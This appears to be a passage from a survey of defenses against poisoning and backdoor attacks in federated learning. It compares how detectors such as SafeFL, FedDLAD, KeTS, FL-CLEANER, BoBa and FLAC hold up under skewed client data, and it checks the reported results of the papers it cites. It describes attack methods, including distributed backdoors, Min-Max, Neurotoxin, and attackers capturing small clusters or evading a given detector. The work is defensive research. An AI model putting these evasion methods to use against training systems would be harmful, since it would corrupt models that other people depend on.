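Experimental results published in 2025 differ on how much label skew harms detectors. In one test, a detector stopped a backdoor almost completely with IID data, but the backdoor succeeded 50% to 96% of the time with skewed data. In another, detection accuracy depended only modestly on the amount of skew. Researchers have hardly tested feature skew.

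### Detection accuracy at different levels of skew

The most detailed comparison comes from Dou and colleagues, who tested seven existing detectors and two versions of their own method, SafeFL.

SafeFL judges each client's model by its loss on a synthetic dataset. For the first 25 or 30 rounds, the server uses the largest-cluster rule to decide which models to average, and it stores the global model from every round. It then creates 100 artificial examples. To improve them, it picks a stored model $w_\alpha$, trains it on the artificial examples for 15 steps to get $\hat w$, and compares the result with the model stored 15 rounds later. It changes the examples and their labels to reduce

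$$\lVert \hat w - w_{\alpha+15} \rVert^2$$

On CIFAR-10 it repeats this 5,000 times. Training on the finished examples should then change the model in roughly the same way as training on the accepted clients' data did.

From then on, the server computes the loss of every client's model on these examples. SafeFL-ML accepts clients whose loss is no higher than the median. SafeFL-CL groups the losses with mean-shift, an algorithm that moves each point toward the densest region nearby and so doesn't need the number of clusters set in advance. SafeFL-CL then accepts the clients in the largest cluster.

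Since a loss is a single number, honest clients with different classes can have similar losses even if their updates point in different directions. This makes them more likely to form a single cluster. But SafeFL-CL relies on the largest-cluster rule twice. If the server excludes an honest subgroup in the first rounds, that subgroup's data don't shape the examples the server later uses to evaluate it.

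Dou and colleagues varied the skew on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, 30 of them malicious. They used these attacks:

- The Trim attack pushes parameters the wrong way and targets rules such as the median.
- The scaling attack is the amplified backdoor described earlier.
- The distributed backdoor attack (DBA) splits a trigger into four pieces and gives each malicious client one piece to plant.
- In the two combined attacks, half of the malicious clients use DBA and the other half use Trim or scaling.
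- The adaptive attacker knows the honest clients' models and the server's defense.

The table gives the percentage of clients that each detector classified correctly at a main-class bias, *q*, of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.

| Attack | FLAME | FLDetector | SafeFL-CL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trim | 71, 78, 77 | 89, 96, 100 | 95, 100, 97 |
| Scaling | 82, 84, 90 | 86, 100, 92 | 93, 100, 100 |
| DBA | 75, 82, 83 | 82, 89, 92 | 93, 100, 98 |
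| Trim and DBA | 74, 81, 83 | 82, 87, 93 | 95, 96, 99 |
| Scaling and DBA | 87, 89, 90 | 71, 69, 74 | 97, 98, 100 |
| Adaptive | 75, 77, 77 | 67, 85, 81 | 93, 95, 94 |

A detector that accepted every client would score 70%. Under the Trim attack, FLAME scored only 1 to 9 points above that across the five levels of skew tested (71% to 79%), while FLDetector scored between 87% and 100%. Under the adaptive attack, skew made little difference to FLAME (75% to 79%) or SafeFL-CL (92% to 95%).

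#### Which end of the scale is more skewed?

With ten classes, *q* = 0.1 makes the data IID, and larger values make them more skewed. Of the 54 combinations of detector and attack, 50 had higher accuracy at *q* = 0.9 than with IID data, which by this definition is the opposite of the expected effect.

Dou and colleagues say that FLDetector struggles with very heterogeneous clients because those clients' updates are hard to predict. By their definition, a higher value on their scale means more heterogeneity, yet FLDetector was more accurate at 0.9 than at 0.1 under all six attacks. In a separate fairness test, they also call 0.1 "extreme data heterogeneity", which contradicts that definition. They may have run the experiments with the scale reversed.

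Another of their tests supports this suspicion. It created strong skew by giving each client only three of the ten classes. Averaged over the six attacks, FLAME classified 77% of clients correctly and FLDetector 81%. These figures are closer to the averages at *q* = 0.1 (77% and 80%) than to those at *q* = 0.9 (83% and 89%). The evidence isn't conclusive, because the two ways of dividing the data differ in more than the amount of skew.

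The choice of malicious clients could also have produced the pattern. By default, the first 30 of the 100 clients are malicious. If Dou and colleagues assigned main classes to clients in order, the malicious clients would be those whose main class is one of the first three. More skew would then make them easier to spot, because their data would differ from everyone else's. The paper doesn't say how clients were assigned to classes.

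SafeFL-CL was accurate at both ends of the scale. Its accuracy never varied by more than seven percentage points under any one attack, and it averaged 97% with three classes per client. But these ways of dividing the data give every class a similar number of clients, so honest clients should be about equally far from the synthetic data. The tests don't include a small honest subgroup with much higher losses than the rest.

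### A detector that works only with IID data

*FedDLAD* (Ding, Yang and Huang, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that skew can make a detector fail, from a test that switched parts of its defense on and off. The first part uses the connectivity-based outlier factor (COF). For each client, the server measures cosine distances along a chain through the client's nearest neighbors. A client far from its neighbors along this chain gets a high score. The server then uses the scores to divide clients into trusted and untrusted groups.

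For each parameter, the second part computes the first and third quartiles of the values that all clients sent. It then reverses the sign of any value, from either group, that is too far outside that range. The third part, called Pardon, averages the trusted clients' updates and readmits the untrusted clients whose updates are most similar to that average.

The table shows how often the backdoor succeeded with IID and non-IID data. Fashion-MNIST is a set of clothing images, and SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers.

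| Parts in use | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COF | 0.3%, then 96.3% | 0.5%, then 85.6% | 0.4%, then 50.0% |
| COF and sign reversal | 0.2%, then 1.8% | 0.4%, then 1.8% | 0.7%, then 8.2% |
| All three | 0.3%, then 3.5% | 0.7%, then 0.5% | 1.0%, then 4.7% |

COF was almost sufficient with IID data, but useless or nearly useless on two of the three datasets once the data were skewed. The sign reversal prevented most of the damage, but it didn't improve the detector's choice of clients, since malicious clients could remain in the trusted group with altered updates.

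Reversing signs can also hurt an honest minority more than excluding it would. Suppose the server trusts all 25 clients in a round. For some parameter, 21 clients send values spread evenly from −0.01 to 0.01, and four honest clients with a rare class send 0.1. If the server uses the common limits of 1.5 times the interquartile range beyond the quartiles, the upper limit is 0.026, so it changes the four values to −0.1. The average falls from 0.016 to −0.016, whereas dropping the four clients would have given zero. Training then moves the model away from values that fit the rare class.

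Pardon is meant to help honest clients that the detector excluded. It raised ordinary accuracy by an average of 1.3 percentage points with non-IID data and 1.2 points with IID data, so it may have helped by adding more training data in general rather than by recovering rare data. It also can't readmit a client whose update has a cosine similarity of zero or less with the trusted average. In the earlier four-class example, the two honest clients' gradients pointed in opposite directions, so if the server trusted one, Pardon could not readmit the other.

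Ding and colleagues found a similar failure in FLAME on CIFAR-10. With IID data, the backdoor succeeded less than 1% of the time under each of three attacks. It succeeded 16.0% of the time with a Dirichlet parameter of 1 and 78.3% with a parameter of 0.5. But on MNIST, more skew seemed to help, with backdoor success falling from 99.2% at a parameter of 1 to 22.6% at 0.5. With Krum, it fell further on MNIST, from 96.7% to 0.9%. These reversals suggest that the particular division of the data, or chance in training, mattered as much as the amount of skew.

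### False positives and missed attackers

An operator can't tell from a single accuracy figure whether a detector misses attackers or excludes honest clients. Dou and colleagues report these errors separately at their default skew of *q* = 0.5, but they appear to have swapped the names of the two.

With 30% malicious clients, accuracy should equal one minus the sum of 0.7 times the false positive rate and 0.3 times the share of malicious clients missed. For FLAME under the Trim attack on CIFAR-10, the reported rates are 9% and 28%, which would give an accuracy of 85%. The reported accuracy is 78%, which matches the formula if the two rates are swapped. The error is even clearer for FLDetector on STL-10, another set of small photographs, where the reported false positive rate is 100% and no attackers are missed. Those rates would give an accuracy of 30%, but the reported accuracy is 70%, so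 FLDetector must have accepted every client. The rates are easily swapped if one part of an analysis treats "honest" as the positive class and another treats "malicious" as positive.

The next table shows the CIFAR-10 results with the labels corrected. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of honest clients flagged and the second is the percentage of malicious clients missed.

| Attack | FLAME | FLDetector | SafeFL-CL |
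|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43, n/a | 35, n/a | 0, n/a |
| Trim | 28, 9 | 5, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Scaling | 20, 7 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| DBA | 23, 7 | 9, 15 | 0, 0 |
| Trim and DBA | 25, 4 | 4, 33 | 6, 0 |
| Scaling and DBA | 16, 0 | 30, 34 | 3, 0 |
| Adaptive | 18, 34 | 13, 20 | 6, 3 |

FLAME usually detected the malicious clients but also rejected many honest ones. It accepted 57 of the 100 clients without an attack and 53 to 59 under the first five attacks, close to its minimum cluster size of 51. Its false positives in these tests therefore seem to depend mainly on that setting, which would explain why skew made so little difference to its overall accuracy.

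When Dou and colleagues increased the malicious share from 0% to 40% under the Trim attack, FLAME's accuracy rose from 57% to 81%. This would be expected if FLAME always accepts slightly more than half of the clients, because it would wrongly reject fewer honest clients as the malicious share grew.

When the Trim and DBA attacks were combined, FLDetector missed a third of the malicious clients but flagged only 4% of the honest ones. Its overall accuracy of 87% doesn't show the difference between these error rates. Without an attack, it flagged 35% of honest clients, even though its gap statistic is supposed to prevent the server from splitting a single group.

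Unless many clients have exactly the same loss, the code for SafeFL-ML must have used a different rule from the one in the paper. The published rule rejects the half of the clients with the highest losses. With 100 clients, 30 of them malicious, it would reject at least 20 honest clients, which limits its accuracy to 80%. Dou and colleagues report 89% to 95% on CIFAR-10. Without an attack the limit is 50%, but they report 94%. This discrepancy is a reason for caution about the other results too, although SafeFL-CL's scores are possible under its rule.

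### Scoring each client without comparing updates

Two other methods from 2025 try to avoid the problem of several honest clusters by giving each client a score that doesn't depend directly on whether its update resembles the others.

#### Consistency over time

Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli (2025), in *KeTS*, compare each client's update with its own previous one, as FLDetector does, but without predicting how the update should change. Every client starts with a trust score of 1. If *S* is the cosine similarity between its last two updates, $u_t$ and $u_{t-1}$, the distance factor is

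$$d = (1 - S) + \lVert u_t - u_{t-1} \rVert$$

and the server subtracts 0.1 × *d* from the score. If *S* is negative, the score drops to zero immediately, and the server never samples that client again. The server estimates how densely the scores are distributed, looks for low-density gaps between groups, and accepts the clients above the highest gap.

The tests used 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. Without an attack, KeTS reached 83.67% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 83.77% for plain averaging. Under six attacks it stayed above 82%. On Fashion-MNIST it stayed above 60%, compared with about 61% without an attack.

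When Gangwal and colleagues increased the skew, models trained with Krum, the median and the trimmed mean became less accurate, while the accuracy of those trained with KeTS stayed stable. What they call "detection accuracy" must be the accuracy of the shared model, because the median and the trimmed mean don't flag any clients. They don't report how many honest clients KeTS rejected.

Skew lets an attacker deviate further without being caught by rules that compare clients, and one of the attacks, Min-Max, exploits this. A malicious client moves its update as far from the honest average as it can while keeping its distance to every honest update within the largest distance between any two honest updates. KeTS measures how much a client's update changes from one round to the next, which Min-Max doesn't limit.

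Slow training probably helped KeTS. Each client had 600 MNIST images and took 15 training steps per round at a learning rate of 0.001, and training stopped after 50 rounds. Other studies reach 98% or 99% accuracy on MNIST, so the model was far from fully trained. While a model is changing slowly, an honest client's successive updates point in nearly the same direction. Near the end of training, when random noise makes up more of each update, some honest clients could produce an update with negative cosine similarity to their previous one and be permanently excluded.

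The method also depends on the length of updates. If an honest client's successive updates point in the same direction but differ by 0.1 in length, the client loses 0.01 of trust per round. If a higher learning rate makes the updates ten times as long, the difference becomes 1 and the client loses 0.1 per round, so its trust score reaches zero after ten rounds.

Gangwal and colleagues acknowledge that KeTS would classify malicious clients as honest if their data were consistently corrupted, for example with flipped labels. They suggest combining KeTS with a rule such as the median, but this would reintroduce comparisons between clients, which skew makes unreliable.

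#### Internal activations

*FL-CLEANER* uses the reconstruction errors described earlier as its scores. Before federated training begins, the server trains a copy of the model on a small set of images and records its activations, the numbers computed inside the network. It then uses those activations to train an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input. Later, it applies the autoencoder to the activations each client's model produces on the same images.

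Before this step, the server subtracts the geometric median of the clients' activations, so the score still depends partly on the other clients. The server then sorts the clients by error and accepts them from lowest to highest until it reaches a gap between consecutive errors larger than 30% of that round's error range. It rejects every client beyond the gap.

*FL-CLEANER* reports experiments on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with 100 clients, of which 30% were malicious and half took part in each round. One division of the data used a Dirichlet parameter of 1. The other gave each client only two classes and unequal amounts of data, from 686 images for the first client to 39 for the last. In both divisions, the method reportedly caught every malicious client under four untargeted attacks and flagged no honest ones. In rounds without an attack, it flagged less than 1% of clients.

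The low rate without an attack is encouraging, but it partly follows from the rule, which accepts every client unless there is one large gap. It doesn't show that the detector can separate honest clients from subtle attackers whose errors fill the gap. The four attacks were also crude. In one, malicious clients sent a model with every parameter set to 0.01, which gives every class the same score. In another, they reversed the signs of the trained weights. *FL-CLEANER* reports that rival defenses still failed against some of these attacks, so the attacks had some value as a test.

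### Feature skew

None of these four studies isolates feature skew. Dou and colleagues come closest with their test on FEMNIST, which is divided by writer. They used 300 clients and compared the same detectors under the same six attacks. The false positive rates below are averaged over the attacks, with the error labels corrected.

| Detector | MNIST with main-class bias of 0.5 | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|
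| FLAME | 21% | 26% |
| FLDetector | 13% | 10% |
| SafeFL-CL | 2% | 4% |

The differences are small and go in both directions, so the test gives no sign that variation in handwriting causes special trouble. But it can't rule this out, because FEMNIST also has 62 classes instead of ten, three times as many clients took part, and writers can differ in how many examples of each character they supply. Handwriting also varies gradually from person to person, whereas different scanners might create two or three distinct groups, so the test provides little evidence about detectors that assume a single honest cluster.

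*FL-CLEANER* notes that most studies use label and quantity skew because feature skew is hard to simulate when a dataset has no natural division. Experimenters can still simulate it by rotating images or adding noise. But the rotation study by Zhang, Williams and Toni didn't test whether a detector could separate malicious clients from the honest groups. The medical study of who is worse off under robust aggregation used real hospitals and attackers, but it compared aggregation rules, not clustering detectors, and its hospitals differed in several ways at once.

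Rotated images would allow a controlled test. An experimenter could give each of four client groups, preferably of unequal size, a different rotation, then repeat the run with every client holding an equal mix of all four. The images, classes and attack would stay the same, and only how the rotations are divided among clients would change. The experimenter would record how often the detector rejects honest clients from each group. The four image sources in PACS would allow a similar test.

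### How comparable are the results?

The next table lists the main results for label skew and the FEMNIST test. The studies measure success differently, so the last column can't be used to rank the detectors.

| Study | Data and partition | Malicious share | Attack | Detector | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dou and colleagues | CIFAR-10, main-class bias from 0.1 to 0.9 | 30% | Trim | FLAME | 71–79% of clients classified correctly |
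| Dou and colleagues | Same | 30% | Trim | FLDetector | 87–100% classified correctly |
| Dou and colleagues | Same | 30% | Trim | SafeFL-CL | 95–100% classified correctly |
| Dou and colleagues | FEMNIST, natural partition | 30% | Average of six | FLAME | 26% of honest clients flagged, 10% of malicious clients missed |
| Ding and colleagues | CIFAR-10, IID and non-IID | 20% | Backdoor | COF alone | Backdoor success of 0.4% with IID data and 50.0% with non-IID data |
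| Ding and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Dirichlet parameter of 0.5 | 20% | Backdoor | FedDLAD | Backdoor success of 2.5% |
| *FL-CLEANER* | MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, two classes per client | 30% | Four untargeted attacks | FL-CLEANER | All malicious clients caught, no honest clients flagged |
| Gangwal and colleagues | MNIST, Dirichlet parameter of 0.5 | 20% | Six untargeted attacks | KeTS | Model accuracy above 82% |

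Most of these experiments cover moderate skew, with Dirichlet parameters of 0.5 or 1. The tests with two or three classes per client are harder, but they can't easily be converted to a Dirichlet parameter. The earlier tests of FLAME by Li, Gu and colleagues suggest that a detector that succeeds at a parameter of 1 may fail at 0.1.

Results for the same detector can be incompatible even with the same dataset and Dirichlet parameter. On MNIST with a parameter of 1, Ding and colleagues report an ordinary accuracy of 98.4% for FLAME, while *FL-CLEANER* reports 9.8% and 16.8% for it under two backdoor attacks. *FL-CLEANER* attributes the low accuracy to FLAME rejecting too many honest clients, but with this amount of skew, rejecting fewer than half of the clients shouldn't bring a digit classifier close to guessing. Differences in the model, the number of rounds or FLAME's noise setting are more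 likely causes. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that FL-CLEANER chooses clients better than FLAME.

#### Attacks that are too weak or not tailored

Some attacks in these comparisons fail even without a defense. In the tests of *FL-CLEANER*, Neurotoxin, an attack that hides a backdoor in parameters that honest training seldom changes, succeeded only 9.1% of the time on MNIST when the server used plain averaging. DBA succeeded 6.1% of the time on Fashion-MNIST, so a defense that brings these rates close to zero has prevented little. The attacks in the other two tests succeeded 95.4% and 100% of the time, and FL-CLEANER reduced both rates to 0.3% or less. But the attack with the 95.4% success rate also lowered the undefended model's ordinary accuracy to 21.2%, which an operator would notice at once.

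The attackers in Gangwal and colleagues' study know the honest clients' updates, but their attack isn't adaptive because they don't try to keep their own updates consistent, which is the obvious way to evade KeTS. Of the four studies, only the one by Dou and colleagues includes an attack that they describe as tailored to the server's defense. SafeFL-CL did well against it, flagging 6% of honest clients and missing 3% of malicious ones on CIFAR-10. This result is more informative than a perfect score against a crude attack, but it covers only one attempt to defeat the detector.

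#### Test conditions that favor one method

All four studies propose a new detector and find that it performs best overall. These comparisons may favor the new detectors, because their designers know them better than the rival methods and can choose their settings more carefully. In SafeFL-CL, the choice of clustering algorithm mattered more than skew did. Clustering the losses with DBSCAN instead of mean-shift lowered accuracy under the Trim attack from 100% to 70%, the same score a detector would get by accepting every client. FLDetector was more accurate than SafeFL-CL under the Trim attack at *q* = 0.7 and 0.9, so Dou and colleagues overstate their advantage when they say that SafeFL-CL had the highest accuracy at every level of skew.

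Client sampling can also change how detectors rank. In the default tests by Dou and colleagues, every client takes part in every round, which suits detectors such as FLDetector that rely on each client's history. FLDetector then classified 96% of clients correctly under the Trim attack. When the server sampled between 20% and 80% of the clients, its accuracy fell to between 75% and 77%. An operator with thousands of phones would sample a much smaller share of them.

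Gangwal and colleagues average their results over ten runs. The other three studies don't report margins of error or repeated runs with new divisions of the data. This matters because a single division decides which classes the malicious clients hold, and therefore which data the server loses when it removes them. Gangwal and colleagues keep the same clients malicious for every defense, which makes the comparison fairer but doesn't show what would happen if clients with rarer data were malicious.

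#### Metrics that hide honest clients

Ding and colleagues combine ordinary accuracy and backdoor success into one score by adding their relative improvements over plain averaging, so the score does not measure how many honest clients the server excluded. On CIFAR-10 with a Dirichlet parameter of 1, Krum reduced ordinary accuracy from 78.3% to 44.9%, but its combined score was still +0.57 because it almost eliminated the backdoor. The MultiMetrics detector kept 75.1% accuracy and reduced backdoor success from 84.6% to 29.6%, yet its score was only slightly higher, at +0.61.

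Even a false positive rate doesn't show whether the server keeps excluding the same clients. SafeFL-CL flagged 6% of honest clients under the adaptive attack, or about four of 70 per round, but these could be the same four every round or different ones. Singh and colleagues counted rejections separately for minority clients, but none of these four studies reports false positives for each subgroup of honest clients.

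## What can replace the assumption of one honest cluster?

To keep several honest subgroups in the model, a server must recognize honest clients by something other than membership in one large cluster. It can look for malicious clients inside each of several clusters, average updates together before filtering them, compare clients with a trusted reference, or filter only the part of the model on which honest clients should agree. FLDetector, which compares each client with its own past updates, and Singh and colleagues' DBSCAN detector, which accepts every cluster, also avoid the single-cluster assumption. However, all of these methods replace that assumption with another.

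### Filtering inside several clusters

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *BoBa*, first estimate which classes each client holds and then compare clients that share a class. (Their method is unrelated to Bao and He's similarly named BOBA.) For each client *k* and class *c*, the server adds up the client's gradient over all the output weights of that class and reverses the sign. The result is

$$u_{k,c} = \sum_{(x,y)} \big(\mathbb{1}[y=c] - p_c(x)\big) \sum_t z_t(x)$$

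where the outer sum runs over the client's examples, $p_c(x)$ is the probability the model gives to class *c*, and $z_t(x)$ are the features that enter the last layer. The term in brackets is positive only for examples labeled *c*. In many networks the features can't be negative, so a large $u_{k,c}$ means that the client has many examples of the class. The server marks a class as present if this number exceeds a threshold.

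BoBa then forms one cluster per class, so it doesn't need to estimate the number of clusters from the updates. A client with several classes belongs to several clusters, up to a cap equal to the average number of classes per client. The server also removes clients from large clusters to keep cluster sizes similar. In an example from the paper, each client belongs to five clusters, and most clusters have six members.

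In a cluster of *n* clients, the server finds each client's *n*/2 nearest neighbors. A client gets one vote each time it appears among another client's neighbors. The server adds up the votes from all clusters and weights each client in proportion to $e^{K}$, where *K* is its number of votes. It also gives a little weight to earlier rounds.

The tests of BoBa used 50 clients, five of them malicious, with ten clients per round. Forty percent of the data was sorted by class before the split, and the rest was divided evenly. On CIFAR-10, BoBa cut the success rate of a plain backdoor attack from 96.0% under ordinary averaging to 0.3%, and raised accuracy on ordinary inputs from 68.3% to 71.6%. Its highest attack success rate across four attacks and three datasets was 0.9%, which is good but contradicts the figure of below 0.1% in the abstract. BoBa continued to perform well with up to about 30%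 malicious clients.

BoBa's exponential weights can greatly reduce the influence of unusual honest clients. A client with three fewer votes than another gets about a twentieth of the other's weight, so BoBa can practically ignore an honest client without flagging it. The server also discards a client's update if the client's trust score in the previous round was below the median. This removes about half of the clients that take part in two rounds in a row, even when nobody attacks. In the attack-free tests, accuracy was still close to that of plain averaging, but as with other detectors, overall accuracy doesn't show what happened to rare classes.

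BoBa handles only label skew. If four groups of hospitals have the same classes but different scanners, the server puts clients from all four groups in every cluster, so the honest clients within each cluster still don't form a single group. The class estimates also reflect the labels a client trained on, even if those labels are false. In the earlier four-class example, the malicious client that relabels class 1 as class 2 would appear to hold only class 2.

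Grouping clients by the similarity of their models avoids the restriction to label skew. In *Robust Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Malicious Attacks*, Alharbi (2025) proposes Robust Federated Clustering, which isolates suspicious models by clustering, combines models around several centers, and then combines the results across clusters. Alharbi tested it against five attacks, with Dirichlet parameters as low as 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST, and reports that it consistently outperformed existing defenses. But keeping more centers is not enough for the server to determine which ones to trust.

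### A majority in every cluster

If a server judges clients by comparing them with the other members of their cluster, it needs an honest majority in every cluster, not just overall. For example, six malicious clients among 100 can make up 60% of a cluster of ten.

BoBa's voting rule can favor malicious clients when they are the majority in a cluster. Suppose each client in a cluster of six votes for its three nearest neighbors, and that honest clients are closest to other honest clients and malicious clients to other malicious ones. With four honest and two malicious members, the honest clients get four votes each on average and the malicious ones get one. With two honest and four malicious members, the numbers are reversed. Three extra votes multiply a client's weight by about 20, so replacing two honest members with malicious ones is enough to shift the rule from strongly favoring honest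 clients to strongly favoring malicious ones.

The attacker gains most by targeting the smallest honest subgroup. If only four clinics have data on a rare disease, five malicious clients that appear to have data on it outnumber them. BoBa can't add more honest clients to that cluster, because only clients with data on the disease may join.

Overlapping clusters give some protection, since a client's total also includes votes from its other clusters. Wang and colleagues tested an attacker that claims to hold every class. The attack failed because the number of clusters per client is capped. An attacker that claims only one rare class would be a harder test, because all its votes would come from the cluster it controls.

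Even attackers who can't choose their cluster benefit from small clusters. Suppose each client independently has a 20% chance of being malicious. If the server divides 100 clients into ten clusters of ten, the chance that at least one cluster has a malicious majority is about 6%. With twenty clusters of five, it is about 70%. Using smaller clusters to separate honest subgroups therefore makes it more likely that attackers control at least one cluster.

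A captured cluster does less damage if the server limits its weight in the final average. With ten equally weighted clusters, attackers who fully control one cluster control a tenth of the average. That may be tolerable if the attack targets overall accuracy. The limit gives less protection to the clinics with the rare disease, because the model then learns about their patients mainly from the attackers. A backdoor may also need only a small weight to succeed.

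### Flagging the tighter group

*A Multi-Granularity Clustering Approach for Federated Backdoor Defense with the Adam Optimizer* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents FLAC, a method that clusters at two scales. Like STAR-FL, FLAC treats close similarity between clients as a sign of an attack. It doesn't preserve several clusters and filter each one.

For each pair of clients, the server combines two cosine distances. One compares the clients' models, with extra weight on the output layer, and the other compares how the models have changed over the last three rounds. The server then connects all clients in a minimum spanning tree, the network with the smallest total distance. It cuts the longest link, which leaves two groups, and flags the group whose members are closer together.

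FLAC also runs DBSCAN on the same distances, with their 60th percentile as the radius. If all clients fall into one cluster, the server treats them all as honest. Otherwise, it also flags the group with the highest internal variance. If more than half of the clients are flagged, the server ignores the clustering result. It clips the remaining models before averaging them.

FLAC depends on an explicit ordering of distances:

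$$H_{\text{honest, malicious}} > H_{\text{honest, honest}} > H_{\text{malicious, malicious}}$$

The four-class example breaks this ordering. The cosine distance between the two honest clients is 2, while the malicious client is only 0.42 from the honest client with the same images and 1.58 from the other. If clients within each of the three kinds send identical updates, the longest link in the tree is 1.58 long. Cutting it separates the honest clients with classes 3 and 4 from the malicious clients and the other honest clients. The group with classes 3 and 4 is tighter, so the server flags it.

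The experiments suggest that the premise holds in some settings. On CIFAR-10 under a label-flipping attack, FLAC reached 88.4% accuracy, compared with 44.2% without a defense and 89.2% without an attack. Over 300 rounds on each of eight time-series datasets, it rejected more than 90% of attackers. Both scales of clustering helped. On one dataset, the tree found 170 attackers and DBSCAN found 165, but only 122 were found by both. Without the tree, average accuracy fell by 22.8 percentage points.

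However, Yuan and colleagues judge FLAC by ordinary accuracy, which a successful backdoor can leave almost unchanged. FLAC also did less well on some datasets. On FaceAll, a time-series dataset, its accuracy under attack was 56.7%, compared with 47.2% without a defense and 89.4% without an attack.

### Averaging before filtering

Bucketing makes honest updates look more alike before the server filters them. As Karimireddy and colleagues define it, the server puts the *n* updates in random order, divides them into buckets of *s*, and averages each bucket. It then applies a robust rule, such as the median, to the averages. The method doesn't depend on whether clients differ by label skew or feature skew, and it doesn't require knowing the number of honest subgroups.

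Their lemma describes both the benefit and the cost. Suppose the expected squared distance between any two honest updates is at most $\rho^2$, and a share $\delta$ of the clients is malicious. For averages $y_i$ and $y_j$ of two buckets that contain only honest clients,

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2 \le \frac{\rho^2}{s}$$

but the share of buckets that contain a malicious client can be as high as $s\delta$. Averaging in pairs thus halves the variance and can double the malicious share, because one malicious client is enough to spoil a bucket.

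#### A case with 20 clients

Suppose eight honest clients send +1, eight honest clients send −1 and four malicious clients copy the +1 updates. The honest average is 0, but the median of the updates is 1. If the server averages the updates in random pairs before taking the median, a pair with one +1 and one −1 becomes 0. The median of the ten pair averages is then 0 in 92% of rounds, 0.5 in 8% and 1 in fewer than 0.2%.

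Suppose the malicious clients send 100 instead. With pairs, they can spoil at most four of the ten buckets, so the median stays between −1 and 1. With buckets of four, they spoil at least three of the five buckets in 86% of rounds, which pushes the median above 24. Larger buckets bring the honest updates closer together but let this attacker control the median in most rounds.

In theory, the right bucket size *s* depends on what fraction of malicious clients the rule can tolerate. Karimireddy and colleagues choose the largest *s* that keeps $s\delta$ at or below that limit, where $\delta$ is the fraction of clients that are malicious. The limit is below one half for both kinds of median and below one quarter for Krum. With 20% malicious clients, updates can be averaged in pairs before a median but can't be averaged at all before Krum. Krum with pairs reached only 53% accuracy in the earlier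 repeated-update test. The theorem doesn't cover that combination, since up to 40% of the buckets could be malicious.

#### What bucketing recovered

Bucketing improved accuracy in the attack-free test on unequal digits, where robust rules had lost the rare classes. Averaging updates in pairs raised the coordinate-wise median from 80.4% to 95.6%, the geometric median from 82.6% to 97.3%, and Krum from 89.9% to 93.3%. Honest clients with rare digits had more influence because the server averaged their updates with others before choosing a representative value.

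With bucketing, the server can't judge individual clients. If it rejects a bucket, it also rejects any honest clients inside, and it can't tell which clients caused the problem. Bucketing is therefore better for limiting damage in a round than for deciding which clients to remove from the system.

### Averaging each client with its neighbors

Random buckets can be unlucky, and they mix extreme malicious updates with honest ones. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, avoid both problems with nearest-neighbor mixing. If *f* is the number of malicious clients the server prepares for, it replaces every update with the average of its *n* − *f* nearest updates, including itself:

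$$y_i = \frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{j=1}^{n-f} x_{i:j}$$

Here $x_{i:j}$ is the *j*-th closest update to $x_i$. The server then applies a robust rule to the mixed updates.

With the same 20 clients and *f* = 4, each client averages 16 updates. If the malicious clients send 100, every honest client averages exactly the 16 honest updates and gets 0, so the median is 0 in every round. Copied updates are harder to deal with. If the malicious clients send +1, there are twelve clients at +1, and each averages twelve +1s with four −1s to get 0.5. The clients at −1 get 0. The median is 0.5, which is better than the median of 1 without mixing but worse than the usual result with random pairs.

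Even with mixing, preparing for an attack can remove all the influence of an honest minority no larger than *f*. Suppose 70 honest clients send 0, 30 honest clients send 1 and there are no attackers. If the server prepares for 30 malicious clients, each of the 70 averages only values from its own group, and the median is 0. If the server prepares for 20, the larger group's averages include ten members of the minority and the median becomes 0.125, well below the true average of 0.3.

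#### The theory and the tests

For a rule with robustness coefficient $\kappa$, Allouah, Gupta and colleagues prove that mixing first gives a coefficient of at most

$$\kappa' \le \frac{8f}{n-f}\,(\kappa+1)$$

This bound has the best possible order of magnitude when the malicious share is small. With one malicious client in 100, it reduces a coefficient of 5 to 0.48. With five, it gives 2.5, and with 20 it gives 12, which is higher than the original 5. The factor in front of $\kappa+1$ is below 1 only if fewer than a ninth of the clients are malicious, so above that share the formula can't guarantee any improvement. Mixing may still help there, but the case for it rests on experiments.

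Those experiments used MNIST with 17 clients, four of them malicious, and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1. The table shows each rule's lowest average accuracy across five attacks. Without malicious clients, plain averaging reached 98.0% accuracy.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbor mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
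| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Nearest-neighbor mixing had by far the best worst-case accuracy under every aggregation rule, even with well over a ninth of clients malicious. But under the "a little is enough" attack, mixing lowered the geometric median's accuracy from 92.0% to 81.3%. The figures somewhat overstate how well all the methods would do in practice, because they are the highest accuracy reached during training rather than the accuracy at the end, and an operator under attack may not know which round was best.

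Nearest-neighbor mixing did not prevent failure in other tests. In the single-digit experiment by Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, four rules failed when more than a quarter of the clients were malicious, and all four used mixing. The defense that fell to 23.4% accuracy under a weak push in the tests by Ergisi and colleagues also used it. Mixing doesn't raise the breakdown point, since that limit applies to every algorithm that trains one model for all clients.

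The server also has to choose *f* and compare every pair of clients. Comparing 100 clients takes 4,950 distance calculations per round, and comparing 1,000 takes almost 500,000. The computation grows only linearly with the number of model parameters, though, and Krum already needs the same comparisons.

### Comparing clients with a trusted reference

The server can use a trusted reference to identify which cluster is honest, even if that cluster is small. EnCAgg (Zhang, Yang and colleagues) assumes that the server knows at least two honest clients. The server doesn't need to know how many of the others are malicious, and malicious clients may be the majority.

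The server first projects each update onto the two directions in which the updates vary most. It then runs DBSCAN, using one of the shorter distances between known honest clients as the radius. If the two clients whose distance set the radius are in a cluster, the server accepts that cluster as honest. To stop attackers from joining through a long chain of neighbors, it removes any member more than three radii from every known honest client.

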